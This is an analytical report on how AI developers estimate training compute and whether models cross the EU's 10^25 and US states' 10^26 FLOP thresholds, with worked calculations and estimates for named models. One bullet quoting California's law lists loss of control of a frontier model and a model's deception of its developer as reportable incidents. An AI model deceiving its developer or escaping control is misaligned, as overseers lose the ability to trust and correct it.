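The European Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty. Erben and colleagues recommend that they keep the chip specifications, utilisation, duration and parameter counts for each stage. They would accept averages for a whole cluster, because with 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour and individual logs become unmanageable. It also helps to record each item left out of the total, with an estimate and a reason, so that the developer can add the missing amount without reconstructing an old run if a regulator rejects the exclusion.

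### Why the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared architecture and hardware estimates in 23 cases where developers had published enough information for both. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

Part of the gap comes from work that the simple architecture formula omits. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent more than the simple one. Utilisation usually matters more. The Commission's example of an image generator comes to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP if utilisation is assumed to be 50 per cent, but 8.6 × 10^22 at 40 per cent, which would put it below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

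A developer can measure utilisation instead of guessing it, but the measurement may add no independent evidence. Engineers often report model FLOP utilisation, which compares the tokens processed per second with the most that the chips could process for that model. This calculation uses the number of operations per token from the architecture formula, so a hardware estimate based on it will match the architecture estimate even if the parameter count is wrong. An independent check requires readings from the chips themselves or another source, such as energy use.

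Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and compare the geometric mean, the square root of their product, with the threshold. If the hardware estimate for the example model's pre-training were 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean would be:

√(6.0 × 10^25 × 8.4 × 10^25) ≈ 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Their annex specifies the harmonic mean instead, which gives 7.0 × 10^25, so the inconsistency matters little here. More seriously, averaging makes sense only when nobody knows why the figures differ. If the hardware estimate is higher because engineers ran experiments on the same chips, averaging adds part of that excluded compute back into the total. The developer should identify the compute used for those experiments and subtract it.

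The Commission did not adopt the averaging rule. Like the Commission, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, accepts both methods. Its 2024 brief, *Measuring Training Compute*, describes the architecture method as more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method, because outsiders can check it without learning the model's design. A developer can reconcile the two recommendations by using the architecture method to make the estimate and the hardware method to test it.

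### Utilisation in reinforcement learning

The hardware method is least reliable for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text, they assume 5 to 20 per cent, a fourfold range.

With rollouts at 10 per cent utilisation and updates at 40 per cent, the example model's reinforcement learning takes about 39 million H100 hours. Suppose the developer kept only that figure. At peak speed, the chips could have performed:

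(3.9 × 10^7) × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The result then depends on the rate that the developer assumes. Pre-training and synthetic text contribute 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP to each total below.

| Assumed utilisation | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.7 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 | No |
| 20 per cent | 2.8 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 23 per cent, the actual average | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |
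| 35 per cent | 4.9 × 10^25 | 1.19 × 10^26 | Yes |

The model crosses the threshold at a utilisation of about 21 per cent. Denain and Wu's whole range for reinforcement learning is below that figure, while the top of their pre-training range is well above it. Their estimates are for H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections, so they are a poor substitute for the developer's own measurements. Utilisation is difficult to measure when rollouts and updates share a chip, because current tools cannot separate the utilisation of two programs running at once.

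Logging the tokens written and the tokens used for updates avoids the problem, since the architecture formula needs no utilisation rate. But the formula has its own weakness with long rollouts. It leaves out most of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it, and this work grows with the length of the text. For a standard design, the omitted share is roughly:

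extra operations ÷ operations in the simple formula ≈ length of text ÷ (12 × width)

Width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. If the example model had a width of 16,000, pre-training on texts of 8,000 tokens would take about 4 per cent more compute than the formula gives. Rollouts of 48,000 tokens would add 25 per cent, or 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, to reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent, but leaving out these two amounts would change it by about 10 per cent. The example model's totals do leave them out, so they assume shorter rollouts or one of the newer designs that reduce the compute needed for attention.

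A footnote in the Commission's guidelines treats the omitted computation as negligible when the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Practically every language model passes that test. A model with a billion parameters would pass even with a context of a billion tokens. The drafters probably meant to compare the context length with the model's width, and a provider with long rollouts should make that comparison instead.

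### Parameters, precision and recomputation

For mixture-of-experts models, developers should count only active parameters. The European Commission's guidelines can be misread on this point because they define the formula's parameter count as the "total number of model parameters". They offer that formula only for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, the Commission's general method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, so inactive parameters add nothing. The Forum's brief does not settle the question. Counting all of Kimi K2's parameters would raise its estimate from 3.0 × 10^24 to about 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, from below the EU's threshold to nearly ten times that threshold.

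Like the Commission, the Forum counts every operation equally whatever its number format, but the format still determines the peak speed in the hardware formula. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for an H800 in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.51 × 10^15 in 8-bit, so choosing the wrong format shifts the estimate by about half. Manufacturers also list a higher peak for sparse arithmetic, which skips parameters set to zero, but ordinary training cannot reach that speed. When one chip runs several formats at once, Erben and colleagues would use the peak for the smallest format, accepting that this may overstate the total.

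For models that store parameters in about one bit, they suggest reducing the formula's factor of 6 to as little as 0.16, which conflicts with equal counting. They derive that figure from energy savings, but an addition that uses little energy is still an operation. The state laws also count integer operations, so a developer would have little basis under them for such a large reduction.

Recomputation is a way to save memory. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs. Instead of storing them all, the software can discard some and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the cost from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. For the example model's pre-training, that would add:

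2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The Commission and the Forum exclude these operations. The Forum reasons that they replace memory and do not make the model more capable. The architecture formula leaves them out automatically, but a hardware estimate based on everything the chips did will include them.

The American statutes do not exclude recomputation. Read literally, "computing for the original training run" includes it, which would take the example model over the threshold even without its synthetic text. A developer could argue that the industry already measured training compute without recomputation when California wrote its law, and that counting it could put two identical models on different sides of the threshold because one developer had more memory. Those are good reasons to leave recomputation out, but a developer within a third of the threshold should record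 how much it used.

### The 30 per cent margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. For the example model:

0.3 × (1.02 × 10^26) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The true total could therefore be anywhere between 7.1 × 10^25 and 1.33 × 10^26. The margin of error is three times the compute for synthetic text, the item that takes the total past 10^26, and almost as large as the compute for all reinforcement learning. An estimate can therefore be accurate enough for the Commission but far too rough to determine whether the states' laws apply.

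In the EU, the 30 per cent margin matters only for models close to 10^25 FLOP. A provider that reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, the threshold applies to the estimate itself, so this provider does not have to notify yet. But a provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 cannot report 9.0 × 10^24 just because the two figures are within 30 per cent of each other.

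The state laws include no margin of error. They apply if the developer actually used more than 10^26 operations, which the example model's developer cannot know for certain. In a civil case, the state would normally have to prove that the total was more likely than not above the threshold, and the developer's own estimate of 1.02 × 10^26 would be strong evidence.

Notifications to the Commission give total training compute to two significant figures, so 1.02 × 10^26 operations becomes 1.0 × 10^26, which does not exceed the US states' threshold of 10^26. A developer should therefore keep the unrounded figure to check against that threshold.

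### When the developer must know

Under the guidelines, an EU provider estimates its total before the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The example model's planned pre-training alone exceeds the threshold, so its provider must notify without waiting to see how much reinforcement learning the model will need. Erben and colleagues consider the provider reasonably certain of exceeding the threshold once it commits the chips, between a few days and two weeks before training starts.

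A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its total. Suppose a model took 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and eight months after its release the provider decides to add 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total will pass 10^25 two-thirds of the way through that run, but the two-week notification period starts when the provider can reasonably foresee this, probably when it approves the run. The heavier duties begin when the total passes the threshold. If the provider had planned a smaller run and the rollouts grew unexpectedly long, the notification period would start when its forecasts showed that the total would pass the threshold.

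Continuous training makes the notification date harder to fix, because there may be no single decision that takes training compute past the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest notification when a provider commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. The Commission's guidelines contain no such period.

California does not require developers to report their compute to the state. But SB 53 covers anyone who has "initiated the training" with the intention of passing 10^26. A developer that plans all the example model's training from the start is therefore covered when pre-training begins, even though the running total will not pass 10^26 until reinforcement learning is about 94 per cent complete. Budgets and chip reservations would be evidence of the developer's intention.

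If the developer released the model after pre-training and decided only months later to add reinforcement learning, it would become a frontier developer when it started that training. It would have to publish a transparency report by the time it deployed the new version, but the statute does not require one for the version already released.

The wording is less clear for a developer that plans to pass 10^26 operations but stops at 9 × 10^25. The developer began training with the necessary intention, but the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and this model was not. The provision on intention makes sense only if the law applies during training, so the developer should comply until it abandons the plan. After that, it would have a good argument that this model no longer brings it under the law.

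### Who can check a count

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can request information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can fine the provider and classify the model itself.

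Providers below the threshold must also document their training compute, training time and energy use, so the AI Office can check a low compute figure against other records. The example model's pre-training took about 42 million chip-hours. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the run used about 58 gigawatt-hours. An official estimating compute from that energy figure, assuming utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent, would get between 3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate would reveal a missing training run but would be too imprecise to settle a dispute over a few trillion synthetic tokens. Erben and colleagues likewise treat a gap between the two methods as implausible only when it exceeds a factor of ten.

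They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This might expose a hidden training run, but a model distilled from a good teacher model or trained on unusually good data would also stand out, so a high score justifies questions but doesn't prove that compute went unreported.

Cloud companies have better evidence, because their billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records set an upper limit on the compute used on that company's chips, but cannot show which jobs were training and which were experiments. Regulators may also have trouble getting them. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues find the legal authority for such requests unclear under the AI Act. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily request the records from their cloud company and submit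 them as proof. Developers that own their chips have no cloud billing records to submit.

Californian officials would not normally see a developer's compute total. The transparency report that SB 53 requires covers matters such as languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not compute. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, while the Attorney General enforces the Act. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have applied from 2030. Illinois requires audits, but a developer that wrongly believes it is below the threshold will not arrange one.

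Employees may therefore be the most likely source of information about a wrong count. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees, as the Act defines them, who report violations to the Attorney General and have reasonable cause to believe what they report. But if the model proves to be below 10^26 and the company has no other frontier model, the company was never a frontier developer. SB 53's protection would then not apply, and the employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In the EU, the AI Act applies the existing whistleblower directive to reports of violations, so protection does not depend on whether a model is above 10^25.

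### Common errors

A developer can catch many mistakes by dividing the architecture estimate by the number of operations the chips could have performed at peak speed. The result is the implied utilisation, which for pre-training should normally be between 20 and 60 per cent.

| Error | Effect on the estimate | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Using all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model | About 32 times too high for Kimi K2 | Implied utilisation above 100 per cent |
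| Using the size of the dataset when the model read it several times | Too low by the number of readings | Implied utilisation close to zero |
| Using the peak speed for the wrong number format | Wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 2 | A similar gap between the two methods |
| Applying pre-training utilisation to reinforcement learning | Usually too high | More tokens implied than the logs show |
| Including recomputation in an EU total | Up to a third too high | Hardware estimate higher by up to a third |
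| Leaving out discarded text | Too low | Tokens generated equal tokens kept |
| Adding a shared base model twice | Too high | The same run appears twice in the list |

The second error can be very large. One of the Commission's reference models has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained for 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. Counting the dataset only once would give about 10^21 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^23, wrongly placing the model far below the 10^23 threshold.

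A developer might also make two errors that cancel, such as leaving out discarded rollouts and applying too high a utilisation rate to the rest, and still arrive at a plausible total. Comparing the two methods for each line, and not only for the sum, makes such errors much easier to find.

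## Do reasoning models cross the thresholds?

The example model's pre-training took 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and all the activities in its history, including pre-training, took 29.2 × 10^25. The table adds one activity at a time, in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the American states' threshold of 10^26 appears as 10.0. On the narrow reading of California's law, the original training run starts with training itself and excludes work that contributed nothing to the final parameters. On the broad reading, it also includes data preparation and false starts.

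| Activity | Adds | Running total | EU guidelines | California, narrow reading | California, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 2.4 | 8.4 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | 0.8 | 9.2 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic text the developer kept | 0.2 | 9.4 | Counts | Excluded | Counts |
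| Synthetic text the developer discarded | 0.8 | 10.2 | Counts | Excluded | Counts |
| Abandoned branch | 1.0 | 11.2 | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Teacher's pre-training | 18.0 | 29.2 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| **Total counted** | | | **10.2** | **9.2** | **11.2** |

On the narrow reading, the model is 8 per cent below the states' threshold and is not a frontier model. Its total is 2 per cent above that threshold under the EU's counting method and 12 per cent above it under the broad reading of California's text. Counting the compute for either the synthetic text or the abandoned branch is enough to put the model over the threshold.

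### The same dispute at the EU's threshold

In the EU, the example model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold on pre-training alone, so counting the other compute doesn't change its classification. But a smaller company might train a model with 40 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens, with a teacher of 100 billion and an abandoned branch also a tenth as large. Every figure in the table would then be a tenth as large. Pre-training and reinforcement learning would take 0.92 × 10^25 FLOP, and the synthetic text would bring the total over the threshold, to 1.02 × 10^25.

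Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider has to notify the Commission. Under the method of Erben and colleagues, which would not count synthetic data generation, the model stays below the threshold. But because of Recital 111, the provider would probably lose if it defended that method before the Court of Justice.

The provider has a better argument after it has notified. As Maldonado points out, it can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. A provider just above 10^25 has a reasonable chance of doing so when other companies use tens of times as much compute, although a well-distilled model might be too capable for this to succeed. The American state laws offer no such rebuttal, so a foundation model trained with 1.02 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model under them even if it performs badly.

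Some developers are close to the EU's threshold. Denain and Wu's figures imply that MiniMax spent about $32 million on final training runs over a year and Z.ai about $27 million. At the middle of the price and utilisation ranges they assume, this buys roughly 1.2 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Those amounts cover all the models each company released in the period, so a typical model was probably below the threshold. A company of this size might reach it within a generation or two, and the timing could depend on how synthetic data is treated.

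### What outsiders can estimate

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it could not rule out. When developers had published enough information, it calculated the compute from the size of the model and its data, or from the chips and the training time. For many closed models, it had to estimate compute from test scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute it knew.

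Epoch AI tested this method on models with known training compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which can misclassify a model near a threshold. Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from the curves was 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU's threshold.

Epoch AI did not use this method for reasoning models such as o1, because they also use extra compute to answer questions, so their scores may relate differently to training compute. Its list includes o1, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without compute estimates. It judged that they were above 10^25 FLOP based on the models they were probably built on and the hardware their developers had.

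Epoch AI's estimates still give a rough upper limit for o1. Epoch puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and thinks reasoning training added less than a tenth of that, so o1 took at most about 4.2 × 10^25 if OpenAI built it from GPT-4o. Epoch's separate analysis of OpenAI's spending gives a range of 1 to 5 × 10^25 for GPT-4o, and even the top of that range leaves o1 at about 5.5 × 10^25, well below the states' threshold. The base model alone therefore put o1, the first well-known reasoning model, above the EU's threshold.

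### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Two models from xAI are the clearest cases above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the training time, the available hardware and statements by the company and Elon Musk. Epoch classes this as one of its more precise estimates, and even if it were four times too high, Grok 3 would still exceed the states' threshold.

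For Grok 4, Epoch AI's figure is about 5 × 10^26. In an analysis of the resources behind the model, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100 hours at a cost of $490 million, but it warns that xAI's statements were often vague and the uncertainty is significant. At peak speed, that many hours would produce:

(2.46 × 10^8) × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP

A total of 5 × 10^26 therefore implies that the chips ran at 56 per cent of their 16-bit peak on average. That is near the top of the usual range for pre-training and looks too high for a model with so much reinforcement learning. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said reinforcement learning used ten times as much compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If half the chip-hours went to pre-training at 40 per cent utilisation and half to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent, the total would be about 2.2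 × 10^26, of which 1.8 × 10^26 was pre-training.

That alternative is less than half of Epoch AI's figure but leads to the same legal result. Grok 4's pre-training exceeds 10^26 in both calculations, so its classification does not depend on reinforcement learning, the hardest stage to measure.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The evidence on OpenAI's models is much less clear. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which would put it below the states' threshold, but the figure is an estimate based on test scores. Allowing for the average error of such estimates gives a range of 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

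Later work by the same institute suggests a higher total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training, with a note that the true cost was probably slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At Grok 4's estimated price of about $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, $200 million would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, while a model trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost only about $63 million.

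Costs and benchmark scores are both weak evidence of how much compute was used to train GPT-4.5, but costs are probably the better guide. Scores indicate how much compute an average developer would have needed to reach them, so they understate the total for a model that performed poorly for its size. GPT-4.5 more likely than not exceeded 10^26 operations, but confidence in this estimate is low.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it gives no figure. It argues that OpenAI had found reasoning techniques that could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI applied as much reasoning training as it could to a smaller base model. Doing the same to a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more time and experiments, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

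GPT-5 was below the states' threshold if GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but it could have been on either side if GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10^26. This comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A rule that counted experiments could therefore rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5.

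Of the well-known releases, GPT-5 may be the closest to the example model, with a moderate base, heavy post-training and a total that could be near 10^26. Epoch AI asks whether a larger model's training should count towards a smaller model's total if the larger model generated training data for the smaller one. No public information shows how much of GPT-5's training text came from a larger model.

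### An open-weight model

Outsiders can say more about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used as the base for Composer 2 in 2026, took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to the secondary figures used earlier. That is below both thresholds, but the estimate may omit the compute used to generate synthetic data, which Moonshot would have to count in the EU if the data was private.

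To reach 10^25 FLOP, the missing generation would have to amount to 4 × 10^24. With a generator of the same size as Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, the number of tokens would be:

(4 × 10^24) ÷ (2 × 3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 6.3 × 10^13

This is 63 trillion tokens, four times as many as Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2, so synthetic text from a generator of that size is unlikely to have changed the result. A generator ten times larger would have needed to produce only 6.3 trillion tokens to change it, which is plausible for a developer that discards most of what it generates. An outsider who knows the published parameter count still cannot rule this out.

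The table compares the models with both thresholds. It uses these estimates and a few others from Epoch AI.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | EU: 10^25 | American states: 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | About 6 × 10^24 | Probably below | Below |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 (range 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26) | Above | Below |
| o1 | At most about 5.5 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
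| o3 | Less than about 6 × 10^25 | Probably above | Below |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 from scores, 2 × 10^26 or more from cost | Above | Uncertain |
| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Probably above | Uncertain |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | Above | Uncertain |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

The upper limit for o3's compute comes from Epoch AI, which says o3 used less than three times as much as GPT-4 and estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

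### The closed models of 2026

There appear to be no independent estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, then more than a year old, as the model with the largest known training run. This is probably due to secrecy, as developers have stopped publishing the figures needed to calculate compute directly, and estimating it from test scores does not work for reasoning models.

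For Astra, there is at least a statement about hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Neither he nor Nvidia's chief executive gave the length of the run. At the speed of the older H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips would take this long to perform 10^26 operations:

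10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 29 days

OpenAI used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are about two and a half times as fast, so the run would have passed 10^26 in 12 days. Even if most of it was reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, it would have taken about 46 days, and large runs usually last two to four months. Astra is therefore very probably a frontier model under any of the counting rules, although these figures cannot show whether its total is 2 × 10^26 or 2 × 10^27.

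Brockman also said that much of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment. That work may have included both training and testing, and both systems count only the training. At this scale, the split doesn't affect whether Astra is covered.

### Conflicting claims about who is covered

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, written after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, states that no current model meets the law's threshold because the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. This was already wrong when Newsom signed the law, because Grok 3 had passed 10^26 seven months earlier and dozens of other models were within one order of magnitude of it. Training runs several orders of magnitude below 10^26 would be at 10^23 or less, about a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

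The claim would have been partly right in October 2023, when the executive order introduced the threshold. According to Maldonado, no model on the market had crossed it then, and Grok 3 was the first to do so. But GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, was already much closer to it than Brookings suggests.

Brookings also names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among the five to eight companies it says the law covers. This is hard to reconcile with its claim about models. Revenue above $500 million does not by itself bring a company under SB 53, because a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer. If every model had been orders of magnitude below 10^26, these companies could have qualified only by having started a far larger training run. The list also omits xAI, the company for which there is the strongest public evidence of a model above the threshold.

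Developers have said little. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reproduced a note by Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not reach 10^26 FLOP, that training it had cost tens of millions of dollars, and that later models were expected to be much bigger. This fits Epoch AI's estimate, which relies partly on the same comment about cost. Mollick does not specify which operations Anthropic included, and California had not yet enacted its sentence on which compute counts.

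In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview under its Frontier Compliance Framework, according to the model's system card. This suggests that Anthropic treats the model as subject to frontier legislation. But the testing is weaker evidence than a compute figure, because a company could run the same tests on a model below the threshold as a precaution.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity instead of making it generally available. A restricted release like this can still be a deployment under California's law. The definition Counsel Stack reproduces covers making a frontier model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Using the model to find weaknesses in the partners' own software probably goes beyond evaluation.

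### When the count changes a developer's duties

California's law covers a person who "has trained" even one frontier model. Grok 3 made xAI a frontier developer as soon as the law took effect in January 2026, although xAI had released the model almost a year earlier. Astra very probably makes OpenAI a frontier developer too, so whether GPT-5 passed 10^26 doesn't affect OpenAI's status now.

For a company already covered, a second model above the threshold brings duties for that model. The developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and, if it is a large frontier developer, include the model in its work on catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents also depends on the model. The law recognises four kinds:

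- theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to a frontier model
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model's deception of its developer, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Suppose xAI had trained the example model, and someone stole its weights and used them to injure people. On the narrow reading, the total is 9.2 × 10^25, so the theft would not be a critical safety incident, even though Grok 3 makes xAI a frontier developer. On the broad reading, xAI would have to report the theft.

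The choice of reading matters much more for a company with no larger model. If the example model's developer paid another firm for access to the teacher, the law doesn't cover the developer at all under the narrow reading. Under the broad reading, it is a frontier developer, provided the compute it paid to use counts as its own. It then has all the duties of a frontier developer, and those of a large one if its group's revenue is high enough.

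A developer that trained the teacher model itself is already a frontier developer because of that model, so the student's total training compute matters only for the duties attached to the student.

The EU classifies each model separately, so large companies have to consider the count for their smaller models too. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10^25 FLOP, and its range for GPT-4o mini is 10^24 to 10^25. Such models are often trained using larger ones, and the compute used to run the larger model can determine how the smaller one is classified, as it could for Meta's Maverick.

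A provider that already has a model with systemic risk must submit another notification and evaluate another model when it crosses the threshold again, but it can use its existing staff and procedures. A provider whose largest model is at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to hire the staff and create the procedures. The same counting decision could therefore cost the smaller company far more.

### Forecasts of how many models will pass

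Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many models will exceed the thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, project total global AI compute, assign part of it to training and divide that part among models of different sizes. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts with the largest training run in each year, which it derives from investment, hardware prices and the run's length. It then uses the historical pattern to place other models below that run.

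| Forecast | Date | Threshold | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 10^25 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 10^26 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | 10^26 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | 10^26 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 per cent intervals. Epoch AI's run from a cautious scenario, in which investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, to an aggressive one, in which it reaches $1 trillion by 2030. If the number in Epoch AI's central forecast grows at a constant rate between the two dates, it would be about 120 at the end of 2028, which is higher than Kumar and Manning's 81 but within their range. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database.

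Neither forecast is a count of legally covered models. Kumar and Manning note that some models will be available only outside the EU and the United States, and that it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose models. They also leave out companies that modify other firms' models, which could raise the number.

Maldonado cites Epoch AI's forecast as evidence that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon capture a couple of hundred. That is a fair description of the models, but the American laws place their main duties on developers, so a company with ten frontier models needs only one risk framework. The number of covered companies will probably grow much more slowly than the number of covered models, although both forecasts expect more firms to train at this scale.

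Both forecasts also depend on how they count compute and models. Kumar and Manning include pre-training and post-training in a model's compute but treat synthetic data generation as a separate use. Epoch AI's database does the same, and its forecast counts distinct training runs, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model. This matches the EU's lifecycle rule fairly well but fits California's law less well, because each version can be a frontier model there.

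### How reinforcement learning changes the forecasts

Counting synthetic data would bring the forecasts forward only slightly. If every model had the same proportions as the example model, including all the generated text would raise each total by 11 per cent. In Epoch AI's central scenario, the compute for the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, so an 11 per cent increase equals less than a month's growth.

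Reinforcement learning has a larger effect in the opposite direction. Forecasts that start from chips have to assume how many operations the chips perform. If a developer moves half of a run's chip-hours from pre-training at 40 per cent utilisation to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent, the total number of operations falls by more than a third. At 4.6-fold annual growth, such a model reaches a given threshold three to four months later than in a forecast based on pre-training.

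Developers may also choose smaller base models because reinforcement learning improves them with so little compute. Epoch AI observed in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year. It expected this pause in growth to end once reinforcement learning became a large part of the budget. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives fivefold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020. Developers have disclosed few recent compute figures, so it is hard to tell how closely the newest models follow that trend.

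How regulators distinguish models could change the numbers far more than either effect. A company might pre-train a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and make four products from it, each with another 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Each product would total 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so there would be four frontier models under California's law. Epoch AI's method would count at most one, and the EU's lifecycle rule would also treat the four as one model. If companies increasingly sell specialised versions trained with this much reinforcement learning, both forecasts will be too low for the American states, even if they are right about the number of base models.

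### Where the counting rule will decide coverage

For a model with the example's proportions, the amount of pre-training at which the total reaches 10^26 differs under each counting rule. The smaller that amount, the earlier a developer is covered.

| What counts | Pre-training at which the total reaches 10^26 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 10.0 × 10^25 |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 6.5 × 10^25 |
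| Plus all synthetic text | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Plus the abandoned branch | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| Plus the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The dispute over synthetic text therefore affects only models with between 5.9 and 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training. A developer whose pre-training compute grows fivefold a year passes through that range in about three weeks. Including reinforcement learning is equivalent to a little over three months of growth, and adding the teacher's training to everything else is equivalent to about seven months.

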